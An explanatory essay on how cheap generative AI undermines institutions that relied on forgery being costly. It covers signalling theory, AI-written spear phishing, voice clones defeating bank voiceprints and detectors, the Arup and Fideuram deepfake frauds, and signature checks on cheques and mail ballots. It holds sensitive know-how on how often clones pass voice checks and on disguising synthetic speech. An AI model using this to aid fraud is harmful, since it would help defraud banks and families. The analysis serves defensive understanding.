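# Institutions that relied on forgery being expensive, and what generative AI breaks

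## How the cost of forgery protected institutions

Banks, courts, government agencies, employers, universities and scientific journals have to act on items they did not see anyone make, such as a caller's voice, a signed letter, a recording, a job application, an essay or a research paper. They have usually not investigated whether each one was genuine, relying instead on the fact that a convincing fake took skill, time or money, so few people could make one and fewer had a reason to. A forgery here means any item made to pass as the work, likeness or sincere effort of a person who did not produce it.

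Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech and video on request, has made many forgeries cheap. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), a viewpoint article from the University of Southern California, treats this as a problem of institutional design, since many procedures were suited to a world in which certain proofs were informative because they were costly to fabricate. An early example is the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, people were pasting the story guidelines into an AI system and submitting the output. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the difficulty of writing had kept submissions to a number that editors could read, and that AI removed this limit.

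### Four costs

The cost of forgery can take the place of checking each item, because a reader only needs fakes to be rare among the items that arrive. Fakes stay rare while they cost more than they bring in. Institutions relied on four such costs, and AI has not lowered them equally.

Most people could not make a convincing forgery at all because they lacked the skill. A fraudster needed a talent for mimicry to impersonate someone on the telephone, and an editor's training to alter a film believably. *The Generative AI Paradox* lists voice acting, video editing and graphic design among the skills that a written prompt or a ready-made service can now replace.

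Forgery takes effort even for someone who has the skill. A tailored letter takes some research on its recipient and some time to write, and the forger has to repeat that work for each new recipient. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, gives the example of dogs' names used to get into bank accounts. A dog's name may open the occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. A weak security question could survive for years because attacking it was so tedious.

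Copying has long made it easy to send letters in large volumes, but an office that receives ten thousand identical letters can see at a glance that they share a source. Writing ten thousand letters that differ in wording and detail used to take something like ten thousand sittings, which protected the attention of the people who had to read them.

A forger who needs helpers risks exposure, because any of them may talk. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime that predates current AI systems, shows how much the need for helpers can limit a crime. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs money mules, who receive the stolen money, often unwittingly, and send it on by a route that the bank cannot reverse. A mule can be used only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, and thieves run short of mules long before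 they run short of passwords. An AI system can replace the letter-writer and the mimic more easily than the mule. The risk of exposure has therefore probably fallen least where a forger has to move money out of a bank, and most where a successful forgery is all the forger needs, as with an essay that earns a grade.

### Spence's argument: a cost that sorts people

A cost can keep fakes rare, and it can also sort people by ability if it is lower for the more able. The standard account is economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can see characteristics the applicant cannot change, such as age, and others the applicant can, such as education. Spence called the changeable ones signals. His critical assumption is that a signal separates good applicants from poor ones only if it costs the good ones less,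 where costs include time and mental strain as well as money. A costly signal, then, is an act that gives others information because it costs less for people who have the claimed quality than for those who lack it.

Spence's example has two groups of workers, one producing 1 and the other 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some threshold of education and 1 to everyone else. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, because the less productive group would also acquire the education if the threshold were below 1, and even the more productive group would not bother if it were above 2. Education adds nothing to what anyone produces in this example, so the employer learns from it only because the more productive workers are the only ones willing to pay for it.

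A cover letter follows the same logic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a good letter takes an able applicant 1 unit of effort and a weak applicant 4, and that being believed able is worth 3 units to either. The able applicant comes out 2 ahead by writing, while the weak one would lose 1 and so does not write. The table shows how these results change as the letter takes less effort, while the employer still treats it as proof of ability.

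| Cost to able applicant | Cost to weak applicant | Able applicant's net gain from writing | Weak applicant's net gain from writing | Who writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 | Only the able |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | Both |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | Both |

In the bottom row everyone writes a letter, so employers learn nothing from one. They will notice this after some hiring, but applicants will keep writing letters. If half of all applicants are able, employers now value an applicant with a letter as an average applicant, at 1.5, and still assume that one without a letter is weak. Each applicant is therefore better off spending 0.1 on a letter. Spence also described this trap, in which a requirement conveys no information but everyone meets it because any applicant who skipped it would be worse off.

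Both applicants also write in the middle row, but their costs still differ. A letter sorts people whenever the prize lies between the two costs, so with costs of 0.5 and 2 it fails for a prize of 3 but would still work for a prize of 1.5. The employer could also ask for twice as much writing, which would bring the costs back to 1 and 4. Once the costs are equal, a letter of any length fails to sort the applicants. The effect of AI on any safeguard of this kind therefore depends on whether it has made the costs equal for honest people and pretenders or has only lowered both.

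Recent theory examines that middle case. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. When less able workers buy it, the most able must meet a higher standard, and unless AI is very cheap they work harder than they did before it existed. As the price approaches zero, either standing out is no longer worthwhile for anyone, or everyone submits the same thing and it reveals nothing about ability. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds that society can end up worse off even where employers still identify every applicant correctly, because the extra work of standing out can exceed the labour that AI saves. These results come from models and do not show how much any real institution has changed. In experiments on hiring and startup investment, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos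 and Wright, 2026) found that giving writers ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent, well short of a collapse. However, *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulates a market in which written applications have lost all value as signals and finds it markedly less meritocratic.

### The forger's sum

An outright forger has a plainer calculation to make than a job applicant. Forgery pays when

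chance of success × gain > production cost + expected penalty

where the expected penalty is the chance of detection times whatever follows from it. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* applies nearly the same condition to online criminals. The gain has to be an average over all attempts, failures included, and the cost has to cover finding victims and turning access into money. The article concludes that cost is "the principal brake on attacker effort".

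Take some illustrative figures again. A forger has a 2% chance of gaining 5,000, which is worth 100 on average, and faces an expected penalty of 20. If the forgery costs 400 to produce, each attempt loses 320. If it costs 1, each attempt makes 79. The tipping point is a production cost of 80, so the cost could fall by three quarters, from 400 to 100, without one such forgery becoming worthwhile. An institution watching its fraud figures over that stretch would see nothing wrong. (Real forgers differ in their skills and their targets, so real figures would turn less sharply.)

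With the same numbers, an attempt that costs 400 has to succeed about one time in twelve to break even. At a cost of 1, one success in roughly 240 is enough, so it becomes reasonable to send poor fakes to unpromising targets. When production is nearly free, an institution can still make forgery unprofitable by pushing the chance of success below 0.42%, raising the expected penalty from 20 to more than 99, or keeping the gain from a single success below 1,050.

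The price of one kind of forgery, the spear phishing email, has already dropped below a cent. These emails use details about the recipient to deceive them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared five language models and found that each email cost between $0.002 and $0.004 to generate. The low price doesn't seem to make the emails less effective. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports a trial with 101 participants split into four groups. The click rate was 54% for messages written by human experts, 54% for fully automated messages, and 12% for a control message. The groups were small, so the match is only approximate, but the trial would have shown a large gap if the automated messages had been much less effective.

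The effect on profits is less certain. The same trial's economic analysis puts the increase at up to fifty times for large campaigns, while INTERPOL (2026) puts it at 4.5 times for financial fraud as a whole. Both estimates are increases, and part of the difference may come from costs that AI does not remove, since after a victim clicks, someone still has to carry out the theft and get the money out. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* had classed any attack that needs separate work on each victim as unscalable. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models remove that barrier, although some of the attacks they tried were still too expensive to run widely at the time.

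### Mental proof

People also forge things that are never sold, such as apologies. A friend who apologises wants to show a state of mind but has no certificate to prove it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) calls such an action a mental proof, meaning something observable that a person does to certify an unobservable fact about their own mind. The paper finds that mental proofs work through two mechanisms.

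One mechanism is the costly signal, in a slightly different form from the cover letter. Anyone can spend an hour thinking about how they hurt a friend, but only a person who values the friendship will think the hour well spent. The signal can therefore work even when the effort is the same for everyone, because the benefit differs. The other mechanism is proof of knowledge, an idea from cryptography. A person shows that they know something by doing what would be close to impossible without knowing it, as a student does when answering an examiner's questions. A good apology needs both mechanisms, because it has to describe the harm accurately, which takes an understanding of the other person, and it has to show effort. An apology fails if it is heartfelt but addresses the wrong offence, or if it is accurate but plainly dashed off.

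A language model can supply the detail in an apology and save the writer the hour it would have taken. In a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher, cited by Wojtowicz and DeDeo, people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Help with spelling and grammar had no such effect. This fits the theory well, since correcting spelling saves little thought. But the participants could take the AI's part into account, while the recipient of an ordinary letter usually doesn't know what part it played. Recipients then suspect sincere writers too. With recordings, this suspicion creates the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

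Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that people outside trusted networks lose most, because mental proof matters most when a person has no other way to establish credibility. Their example is a student in a developing country without a working accreditation system. A thoughtful email to a busy professor used to show both ability and motivation, and could lead to mentoring or training. If anyone can produce an equivalent email from a one-line prompt, the professor has little reason to answer it. A student at a well-known university loses much less, because they also have a transcript, a supervisor and a reference.

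The effort of writing a letter was never a clean measure of ability. A gifted engineer writing in a third language had to work as hard on a letter as a weak applicant, and a rich but mediocre applicant could hire someone to write it. Schneier and Sanders note that the wealthy have always had help with their prose, and see no harm in a job seeker using AI to polish a true account of themselves. Cowgill and colleagues have some evidence that, among writers from non-English-speaking countries, AI helped experts considerably more than non-experts, and that evaluators became better at telling the two groups apart. Spence also noticed that signalling can be wasteful. In his example with two groups of workers, every worker would be better off in a market with no signalling if the groups were the same size. So an outsider may gain when writing becomes easier if the reader still has something of substance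 to judge, such as a business plan or code, but a student who has only an email to show is worse off than before.

### Checking the content and checking the origin

Ghostwriters, forged signatures and paid letter campaigns are much older than AI, and institutions had ways of catching them. Some of these methods check an item's content and others check its origin, and the two are easily confused. Checking content means examining the item itself, such as whether the voice sounds right, the handwriting matches, or the essay reads as if its writer understood the book. Detectors, programs that estimate from an item's content whether AI made it, also check content. Checking origin means establishing where an item came from and who has handled it since. A bank does this when it calls a customer back on a number it already holds, and a court does it when it asks for the chain of custody, the record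 of everyone who has held an exhibit.

Production cost mostly protected the first group. Close inspection of content gave good evidence of its origin as long as content of that quality was hard to produce without the right origin. AI has removed that difficulty, and better inspection only partly makes up for the loss. *The Generative AI Paradox* notes that detection becomes less reliable after someone compresses, re-encodes or deliberately alters a file. It argues that high-stakes decisions need provenance, a record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since, more than a classifier's probability. Vaccari's model also relies on an origin check. The evidence in that model that is hardest for AI to replace is a supervised work trial, in which the employer watches the applicant do the work.

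An origin check can establish that a letter came from the person who signed it, but not that its contents are true. A reader who wants only a mathematical proof can check the proof itself, so its origin doesn't matter. Origin matters when an item is used as evidence of something else, such as a student's understanding, a customer's consent or a citizen's opinion.

Origin checks also tend to favour people the institution already knows. *Clarkesworld* eventually reopened, saying that it had an adequate way of telling human stories from machine-made ones. Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep doing this, and expect that a magazine which wants only human work will have to restrict itself to authors it trusts. Unpublished writers would find that rule harder to satisfy than the old requirement of a good story.

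## Voice and face as proof of identity in banking and payments

For more than a decade, some banks have kept a voiceprint, a numerical description of a customer's voice, to compare with callers' voices. Kassis and Hengartner's *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* dismisses human mimicry as a real threat to these systems, since a voiceprint partly reflects the shape of the speaker's vocal tract and larynx. Almost no one had the skill to pass as a customer, but software can now do it.

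### From a spoken phrase to a decision

A customer enrols by repeating a phrase. Software extracts features of the voice, some physical and some habitual, such as accent and rhythm, and turns them into a list of numbers, which the bank stores as the voiceprint. On a later call the customer gives a name or account number and speaks again. The software makes a second list and scores how similar the two are. A common score is the cosine similarity,

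s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where *a* is the stored list and *b* the new one. The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The bank accepts the caller if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Nobody sounds exactly the same twice, so genuine customers don't score 1. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for two recordings of one person. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore turn away many of the bank's own customers (false rejections). Lowering the threshold lets in more of them, but also more strangers (false acceptances). Where compliance rules are strict, banks commonly choose a threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000.

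That figure describes strangers speaking in their own voices, so it measures how often two people happen to sound alike. A cloning system learns from recordings of the customer to produce speech with much the same features that the voiceprint records, so a good clone should get a high score. The software measures the resemblance correctly, but the bank is wrong to conclude from it that the customer is on the line.

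Banks can add two further checks. They can ask for a random phrase and use speech recognition to confirm the words, which defeats a thief who replays an old recording. This does little against a clone, which can speak any text. Banks can also use anti-spoofing software, which tries to detect machine-made speech. Once clones pass the voiceprint and the random phrase, the whole check depends on this software.

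Face checks work the same way, except that the user looks into a camera and often has to turn or wave instead of saying the random phrase. An attacker may be able to bypass the camera or microphone with an injection attack, feeding generated images or sound directly into the app as if the phone had recorded them.

### Clones against voiceprints

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Vice that they had used a clone of their own voice to get into their Lloyds Bank account. Cox made the clone from about five minutes of recorded speech. Lloyds's system rejected it several times before accepting it. Cox also had to give a date of birth, and could then see the balance and recent transactions. The cloning service was free, but Cox tested only one account at one bank and, as its owner, could make clean recordings at will.

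Kassis and Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, attacked the full set of checks under the conditions a careful bank would impose: a random phrase, a few seconds to answer, a handful of attempts and no access to the system's internals. Their program removed the traces detectors use to recognise machine speech. They tested it on 14 detectors and five voiceprint systems, and succeeded up to 99% of the time within six tries. The university's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* explains that the 99% rate came from some of the less sophisticated systems. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial service for call centres, the attack worked in 10% of single four-second attempts and over 40% of the time within thirty seconds.

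If each try had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of three tries would succeed 27% of the time, and at least one of six 47% of the time. Locking an account after three failures therefore helps its owner somewhat, but it helps the bank less, because a thief with recordings of a hundred customers could try each account once and expect to open about ten.

Hong and colleagues tested clones from ordinary cloning software without any such disguise. They trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then used each system to produce 20 minutes of cloned speech per person. With the threshold set to admit one stranger in 10,000, the voiceprint software accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones from the three systems. Clones from the most successful system had an average similarity of 0.679, well inside the range for genuine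 customers, so a threshold high enough to stop them would also reject a great many customers. The voiceprint software was a single research model that the team trained on a public collection of speech, although the paper calls its targets commercial. A bank's own system might do better or worse.

The researchers also trained a detector on speech from the same three cloning systems. They measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of clones it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags.

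| Speech used in the test | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Clones from the three familiar systems | 0.83% |
| Two sets of English recordings | 3.48% and 4.59% |
| Familiar systems, with background noise | 16.24% |
| The same, after training on noisy speech | 2.55% |
| Clones from eight unfamiliar systems | 24.84% |

Changing the language hurt the detector's performance modestly, and training largely fixed its problems with noise. Changing the cloning system hurt it much more. Hong and colleagues explain that the detector had mostly learned the flaws of the systems it was trained on, such as small breaks in the sound wave, rather than any general mark of machine speech. Newer systems build speech differently, so they leave different flaws, and they imitate breathing and natural rhythm better. The test with unfamiliar systems used only 326 clips, so the figure could easily be several points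 off, but not by nearly enough to bring it back to 0.83%.

Suppose 100 calls in a million use cloned voices. At an error rate of 0.83%, the detector catches about 99 of them and wrongly flags about 8,300 customers, whom the bank could put through an extra check. At 24.84%, it catches about 75 and wrongly flags about 248,000 customers.

Vendors report better results. Vijay Balasubramaniyan of Pindrop, which sells voice security to large banks, told US senators in a written statement that its detector was over 99% accurate, and 90% accurate on cloning systems that were new to it, which implies an error rate about ten times as high for unfamiliar clones. Pindrop trained it on twenty million samples, far more than Hong and colleagues had, which could account for much of the gap between their results. But these are the company's own figures, and accuracy is a poor guide to the rate of false alarms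 unless the mix of real and fake calls is also known.

### Clones against people

In the best-known thefts, the clone deceived a person who was authorized to make the payment and did so. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million this way in Hong Kong in 2024. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), an employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer appeared to confirm the request. The video was a deepfake, AI-made footage that appears to show a real person. It was sensible for the employee to doubt a written message and believe a face, because for most of history a moving face was much harder to forge.

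A larger theft followed in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the loss at €95 million, citing two people familiar with the matter; both banks declined to comment. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas deal that Intesa supposedly could not handle itself because of technical problems. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at an international law firm then confirmed the instruction. The chairman knew this lawyer personally and recognised the voice. After receiving emails with the account details that appeared to come from the law firm, he told the finance department to pay. According to Il Post, the sum was normal for a deal of this type.

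The fraudsters initiated both the written request to the chairman and the phone call confirming it, so the call only resembled a second-channel check, which confirms a request through a separate route already known to be genuine. If the chairman had called the lawyer's office on a number already in the files, the real lawyer would probably have answered.

Fideuram noticed irregularities soon after the transfers and alerted other banks and the authorities, who recovered more than half of the money. About €36 million, some 38% of the total, disappeared through a chain of accounts and into cryptocurrency. AI had made the lawyer's voice cheap to imitate, but the fraudsters lost most of the money while moving it out of the banking system, though they kept enough to pay for many failed attempts.

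Fraudsters use the same method on families by posing as a relative in trouble. The caller uses a cloned voice to describe an accident or an arrest and asks for money at once. Fraudsters have told grandparents such stories for years, relying on a bad line and the listener's fear to keep them from noticing the wrong voice. With a clone, they can also try the story on parents, siblings and friends, who know the voice better.

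### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025, the latest full year of official American figures. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) breaks down these losses, and cloned voices account for surprisingly little of the amount that can be separated by type. Investment fraud makes up $632 million. Businesses lost just over $30 million to AI-assisted email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, sometimes with a cloned voice on a follow-up call. Victims of family-emergency calls lost just over $5 million, and faked job candidates caused about $13 million in losses. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total.

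All of these figures count only frauds in which the victim noticed that AI was involved and reported it, so they miss the most successful clones. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI warned the figures may be too low. Email compromise cost $3.05 billion, of which 1% is confirmed to have involved AI, and nobody can tell from the complaints how much of the other 99% did. One more case like Fideuram, where the initial loss was about $108 million, would have more than quadrupled the business figure.

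The figures are also a poor measure of how secure voiceprints are. IC3 sorts losses by type of fraud, and its ten largest types include investment fraud, email compromise and romance scams, but not the use of cloned voices to fool a bank's voice check, so a low total for AI-assisted email compromise is not evidence that these checks work.

### Voice as one layer among several

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that it was alarming that banks still accepted a voiceprint as proof of a caller's identity. He warned of a "significant impending fraud crisis" (Fortune, 2025). *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) also reports his remark that AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint. Altman thought much the same of checks that ask for a selfie or a wave.

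Biometric Update's *Altman denounces voice, face biometrics, prophecies 'intelligence too cheap to meter'* pointed out that Altman has a commercial interest in the issue. He backs World, a project that scans irises to issue a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a distinct real person. This interest is a good reason to be wary of the remedy, but Cox and the Waterloo researchers, who were not promoting iris scanners, had reached similar conclusions about voiceprints.

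The banks' best defence is that no sensible bank relies on voice alone. Lloyds made this argument in its 2023 response to Cox. It described voice as an optional part of a layered approach and safer than security questions. It also said that voice checks had significantly reduced telephone banking fraud, and that it had not seen a cloned voice used to defraud its customers. The comparison with security questions is fair, since a thief can buy the answers to many of them. Tiffani Montez, an analyst quoted in American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, would also keep voice as one of several signals, such as typing rhythm, and have banks demand stronger proof when something looks suspicious.

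How much a second check helps depends on what the thief already has. If a clone passes the voice check half the time and a second, independent check stops 99 thieves in 100, only one attempt in 200 gets through. If the second check is a date of birth that the thief has found online, it stops nobody, and half the attempts still succeed. Cox faced almost exactly this combination of checks. "Fully defeated" overstates the results against the stronger systems, some of which rejected most single attempts, but it reasonably describes a voiceprint that needs only a date of birth alongside it to unlock an account.

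American officials raised concerns well before Altman's speech. The chair of the Senate banking committee pressed six US banks about their voice checks in May 2023, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator, responded to Cox's test by warning companies that it would hold them accountable for "shoddy practices", but it did not single out voice.

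Written guidance is now firmer. In July 2025, the US standards agency NIST issued a revised authentication guideline as part of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025). The guideline does not allow a biometric such as a voice or a face to serve as authentication by itself, according to *New NIST Identity Proofing and Authentication 'Bible' Out*, a summary by the security vendor Outseer. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the wider revision also requires defences against injection attacks. NIST writes its guidelines for federal agencies, so private banks may follow them but don't have to. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the EU's AI Act lacks rules on verifying identity that it should have.

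Banks' direction is less clear. *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the industry reconsidering both voice and face checks. Investors are still putting money into voice technology. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports a $25 million funding round for the voice company Modulate and a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion voice detection checks a year by 2028. Much of that money is going into detectors, so part of the industry is trying to keep voice checks usable rather than replace them.

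### What can take the place of a voice

The most complete replacement is a key bound to a device. When a customer registers a phone, the phone creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one in protected hardware and sends the public one to the bank. At each login, the bank sends a new random number. The customer unlocks the phone, which signs the number with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. A copy of one login can't be used for the next, and the login doesn't depend on the customer's voice. The customer may still unlock the phone with a face or a fingerprint, but a thief with a perfect copy of the face would also need the phone.

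However, a customer who loses a phone must persuade the bank to register another. If the helpline checks only the caller's voice and date of birth, a thief can bypass the key by ringing the helpline. Passkeys, a widely used form of these keys, often avoid this problem because they are copied to the customer's other devices through a cloud account, but a thief can then attack that account.

A key would not have protected Fideuram, because the chairman was the real chairman and would have passed any identity check, however strong. A grandmother who logs in to her own account to pay a grandson's bail would also pass. In both cases the customer is genuine but mistaken about who is making the request.

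Confirmation in an app helps a little more with this problem. The bank displays the amount and the recipient, and makes the payment only when the customer approves them on a registered phone. A thief who has fooled the call centre still can't send money without the customer noticing. But a deceived customer will approve a payment they believe is legitimate, perhaps with the fraudster on the line explaining why the recipient's name looks odd.

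Delays on large transfers give the deceived person time to find out, which reduces the forger's chance of success without anyone having to recognise a fake. At Fideuram the alarm was raised quickly, but after the money had left. A day's hold might have allowed the payment to be cancelled, so that the money didn't have to be recovered. Delays also hold up honest customers who need to complete a house purchase. Fraudsters can get around a delay by splitting a payment into sums too small to trigger it, or by keeping up the deception until it ends. Delays are most useful when someone uses the time to check the request.

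CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026), from a face-recognition vendor, lists second approvers and call-backs among the measures that banks are adding for large transfers. A second approver helps only if they check the request independently. At Fideuram, the chairman would have sincerely said yes if a finance officer had asked whether the payment was genuine.

Calling back is still a useful check if the number was on file before the suspicious message arrived, because the call tests who controls that line. A cloned voice doesn't help the fraudster unless they have also diverted the line or altered the file. If the number came in the message itself, the call goes straight to the fraudster. SecureWorld warns that neither a familiar voice nor a call-back to a "known" number is reliable any longer, which is right about the voice but too sweeping about the number. The person checking has to place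 the call, and an employee may hesitate to ring a chief executive who has just demanded speed and secrecy. An employer can help by making the call compulsory above a certain sum, so that employees can make it without seeming to accuse the boss of being an impostor.

Families can do the same by hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number. Fraudsters often anticipate this by claiming that the phone is broken or that the police have taken it. A code word agreed in advance would still work then, provided that the family has kept it private and a frightened parent remembers to ask for it.

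## Signatures and handwritten letters

A signature on a cheque or ballot envelope is supposed to show who signed it, and a handwritten letter shows that the writer spent time on the reader. AI has probably weakened letters as evidence more than signatures, which were a weak check long before AI could generate them.

### What a checker compares

Nobody signs exactly the same way twice, so a checker has to judge whether two signatures differ by more than one person's normally do. American election workers compare features such as slant, according to Ballotpedia's *How do election workers match signatures?* Forensic document examiners, who testify about handwriting in court, work more slowly. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) describes their usual method. The examiner studies each sample under magnification to see whether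 someone wrote it freely and naturally, compares the samples side by side, weighs the similarities against the differences, and has a colleague verify the conclusion. A forger often gets the shape right but draws it slowly, which leaves hesitant lines.

A scan of a signature keeps the shape but loses most of the evidence of movement, whereas a signature pad can record the pen's position and pressure over time. Singhal and Sundaram (2026), in *GAFSV-Net*, trained software on the same signatures in both forms. Against deliberate imitations, known as skilled forgeries, its equal error rate was 15.68% when given only an image of the pen's path, and 6.01% when given the speed, direction and changes in pressure. Against other people's ordinary signatures, the error rates were about 2% with the image and 1% with the movement data, so shape is enough to tell honest signers apart but is much less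 useful against a practised forger. The images in this test left out shading and line width, so a good scan might do somewhat better.

### How often checkers are wrong

*Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues, 2001) tested examiners and laypeople on genuine and forged signatures. *Self-Supervised Diffusion Models for Handwritten Signature Verification via Ruin Reconstruction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested software on scanned signatures in five languages, with one genuine signature to compare each against. The two studies used different signatures, so the human and software results are only roughly comparable.

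| Checker | Forgeries accepted | Genuine signatures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained examiners | 0.49% | 7.05% |
| Laypeople | 6.47% | 26.1% |
| Software, Bengali signatures | 1.85% | 1.84% |
| Software, English signatures | 6.92% | 6.92% |
| Software, Persian signatures | 23.48% | 23.49% |
| Software trained on English, tested on Hindi | 29.04% | 29.04% |

Like the voice detectors, the software did much worse on unfamiliar material. It can also learn to rely on differences unrelated to the handwriting. On the English set, several earlier programs had perfect scores because the genuine signatures had grey backgrounds and the forgeries had white ones. Zhang and colleagues removed the backgrounds before testing their own program.

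Handwriting examiners make fewer errors than laypeople partly because they are more cautious. *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination* (Crot and Marquis, 2024) found average error rates on signatures of 2.5% for experts and 19.55% for laypeople. Across signatures and longer texts, experts declined to reach a conclusion 22% of the time, compared with 8% for laypeople.

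The error rate depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. Hicklin and colleagues gave 86 examiners samples of handwritten text without signatures. For comparisons between different writers, they chose people with similar handwriting. The examiners firmly attributed the text to the wrong person in 3.1% of those comparisons. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that this figure in effect counts inconclusive answers as correct, and gets 3.6% without them. Including the cases in which examiners wrongly said "probably" raises the rate to about 9%.

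People are poor at telling even their own signatures from copies. In *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, Kazmierczyk and Turner (2021) scanned the signatures of 100 people and traced copies using a tablet, a digital pen and ordinary image software, without AI. Each copy took about six minutes. A week or more later, the participants identified which signatures were genuine with 57.6% accuracy, and accepted about 41% of the copies as their own.

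### Cheques

Thieves often do not need to forge the signature on a cheque. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, reviewed banks' reports of fraud involving cheques stolen from the post. Thieves had altered the cheque in about 44% of the reports, used it as a template for counterfeits in 26%, and signed it fraudulently in 20%. A thief who changes the payee or the amount leaves the real signature in place, so the cheque would pass even a perfect signature check. A counterfeiter can copy the signature from the stolen cheque.

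Cheque fraud was growing before AI image tools were in wide use. Banks filed over 350,000 reports of possible cheque fraud in 2021, 23% more than in 2020, and a FinCEN alert links the surge to mail theft. Banks process most cheques by machine, and a person generally looks at the signature only on large or suspicious ones.

Many businesses use a service called positive pay. The business sends its bank a list of the cheques it has issued, and the bank queries any cheque whose number, amount or, in some versions, payee doesn't match. This catches many altered and counterfeit cheques however good the signature is, so AI-made signatures matter less than they would if banks relied on signatures to stop thieves.

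### Mail ballots

Thirty-one US states require election workers to check the signature returned with a mail ballot against one on file. A forger also needs the ballot and envelope that officials sent to a registered voter. If that voter asks for a replacement or turns up to vote, the records will show a conflict. Each forged ballot gains a single vote and can bring a prison sentence. The difficulty of imitating a signature was already a minor deterrent compared with the expected penalty and the work of stealing envelopes, so AI does little to make this fraud more attractive.

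Most of the mail ballots that the signature check rejects come from honest voters. According to Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2024*, officials rejected 584,463 of about 48 million mail ballots in that year's general election, and gave a non-matching signature as the reason for 40.7% of the rejections, or about 238,000 ballots. In 2020, Good Morning America reported an estimate by the political scientist Alexander Street that a ballot rejected for its signature was 97% likely to be valid. If that also held in 2024, the check wrongly rejected about 230,000 ballots.

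Some groups of voters have their ballots rejected more often than others. American Democracy Minute's *Washington State 2022 Audit of Rejected Mail Ballots Offers Valuable Insights* (2025) reports that in 2020 the state's counties rejected 2.6% of ballots from voters aged 18 to 21 and 2.5% from Black voters, while one county's overall rate was 0.02%. Non-native English speakers were 47% more likely than others to have a ballot rejected. The auditors agreed with 98.7% of the counties' decisions, which suggests the decisions were consistent. But an auditor who compares the same two signatures can make the same mistake as the county, so agreement can't show how many of the rejected ballots were signed by the real voter.

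Stricter matching would make this much worse. Suppose that one ballot in 10,000 carried a forged signature and every checker performed like Kam's trained examiners. Across 48 million ballots, the checkers would catch nearly all of the 4,800 forgeries but also challenge about 3.4 million honest voters, roughly 700 for each forgery. In practice, officials are far more lenient. The University of Washington's *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (2026) finds that the state's officials challenged 1.6% of nearly 24 million ballots between 2020 and 2024, including envelopes with no signature. This leniency presumably lets some forgeries through, which is tolerable only because few people attempt them.

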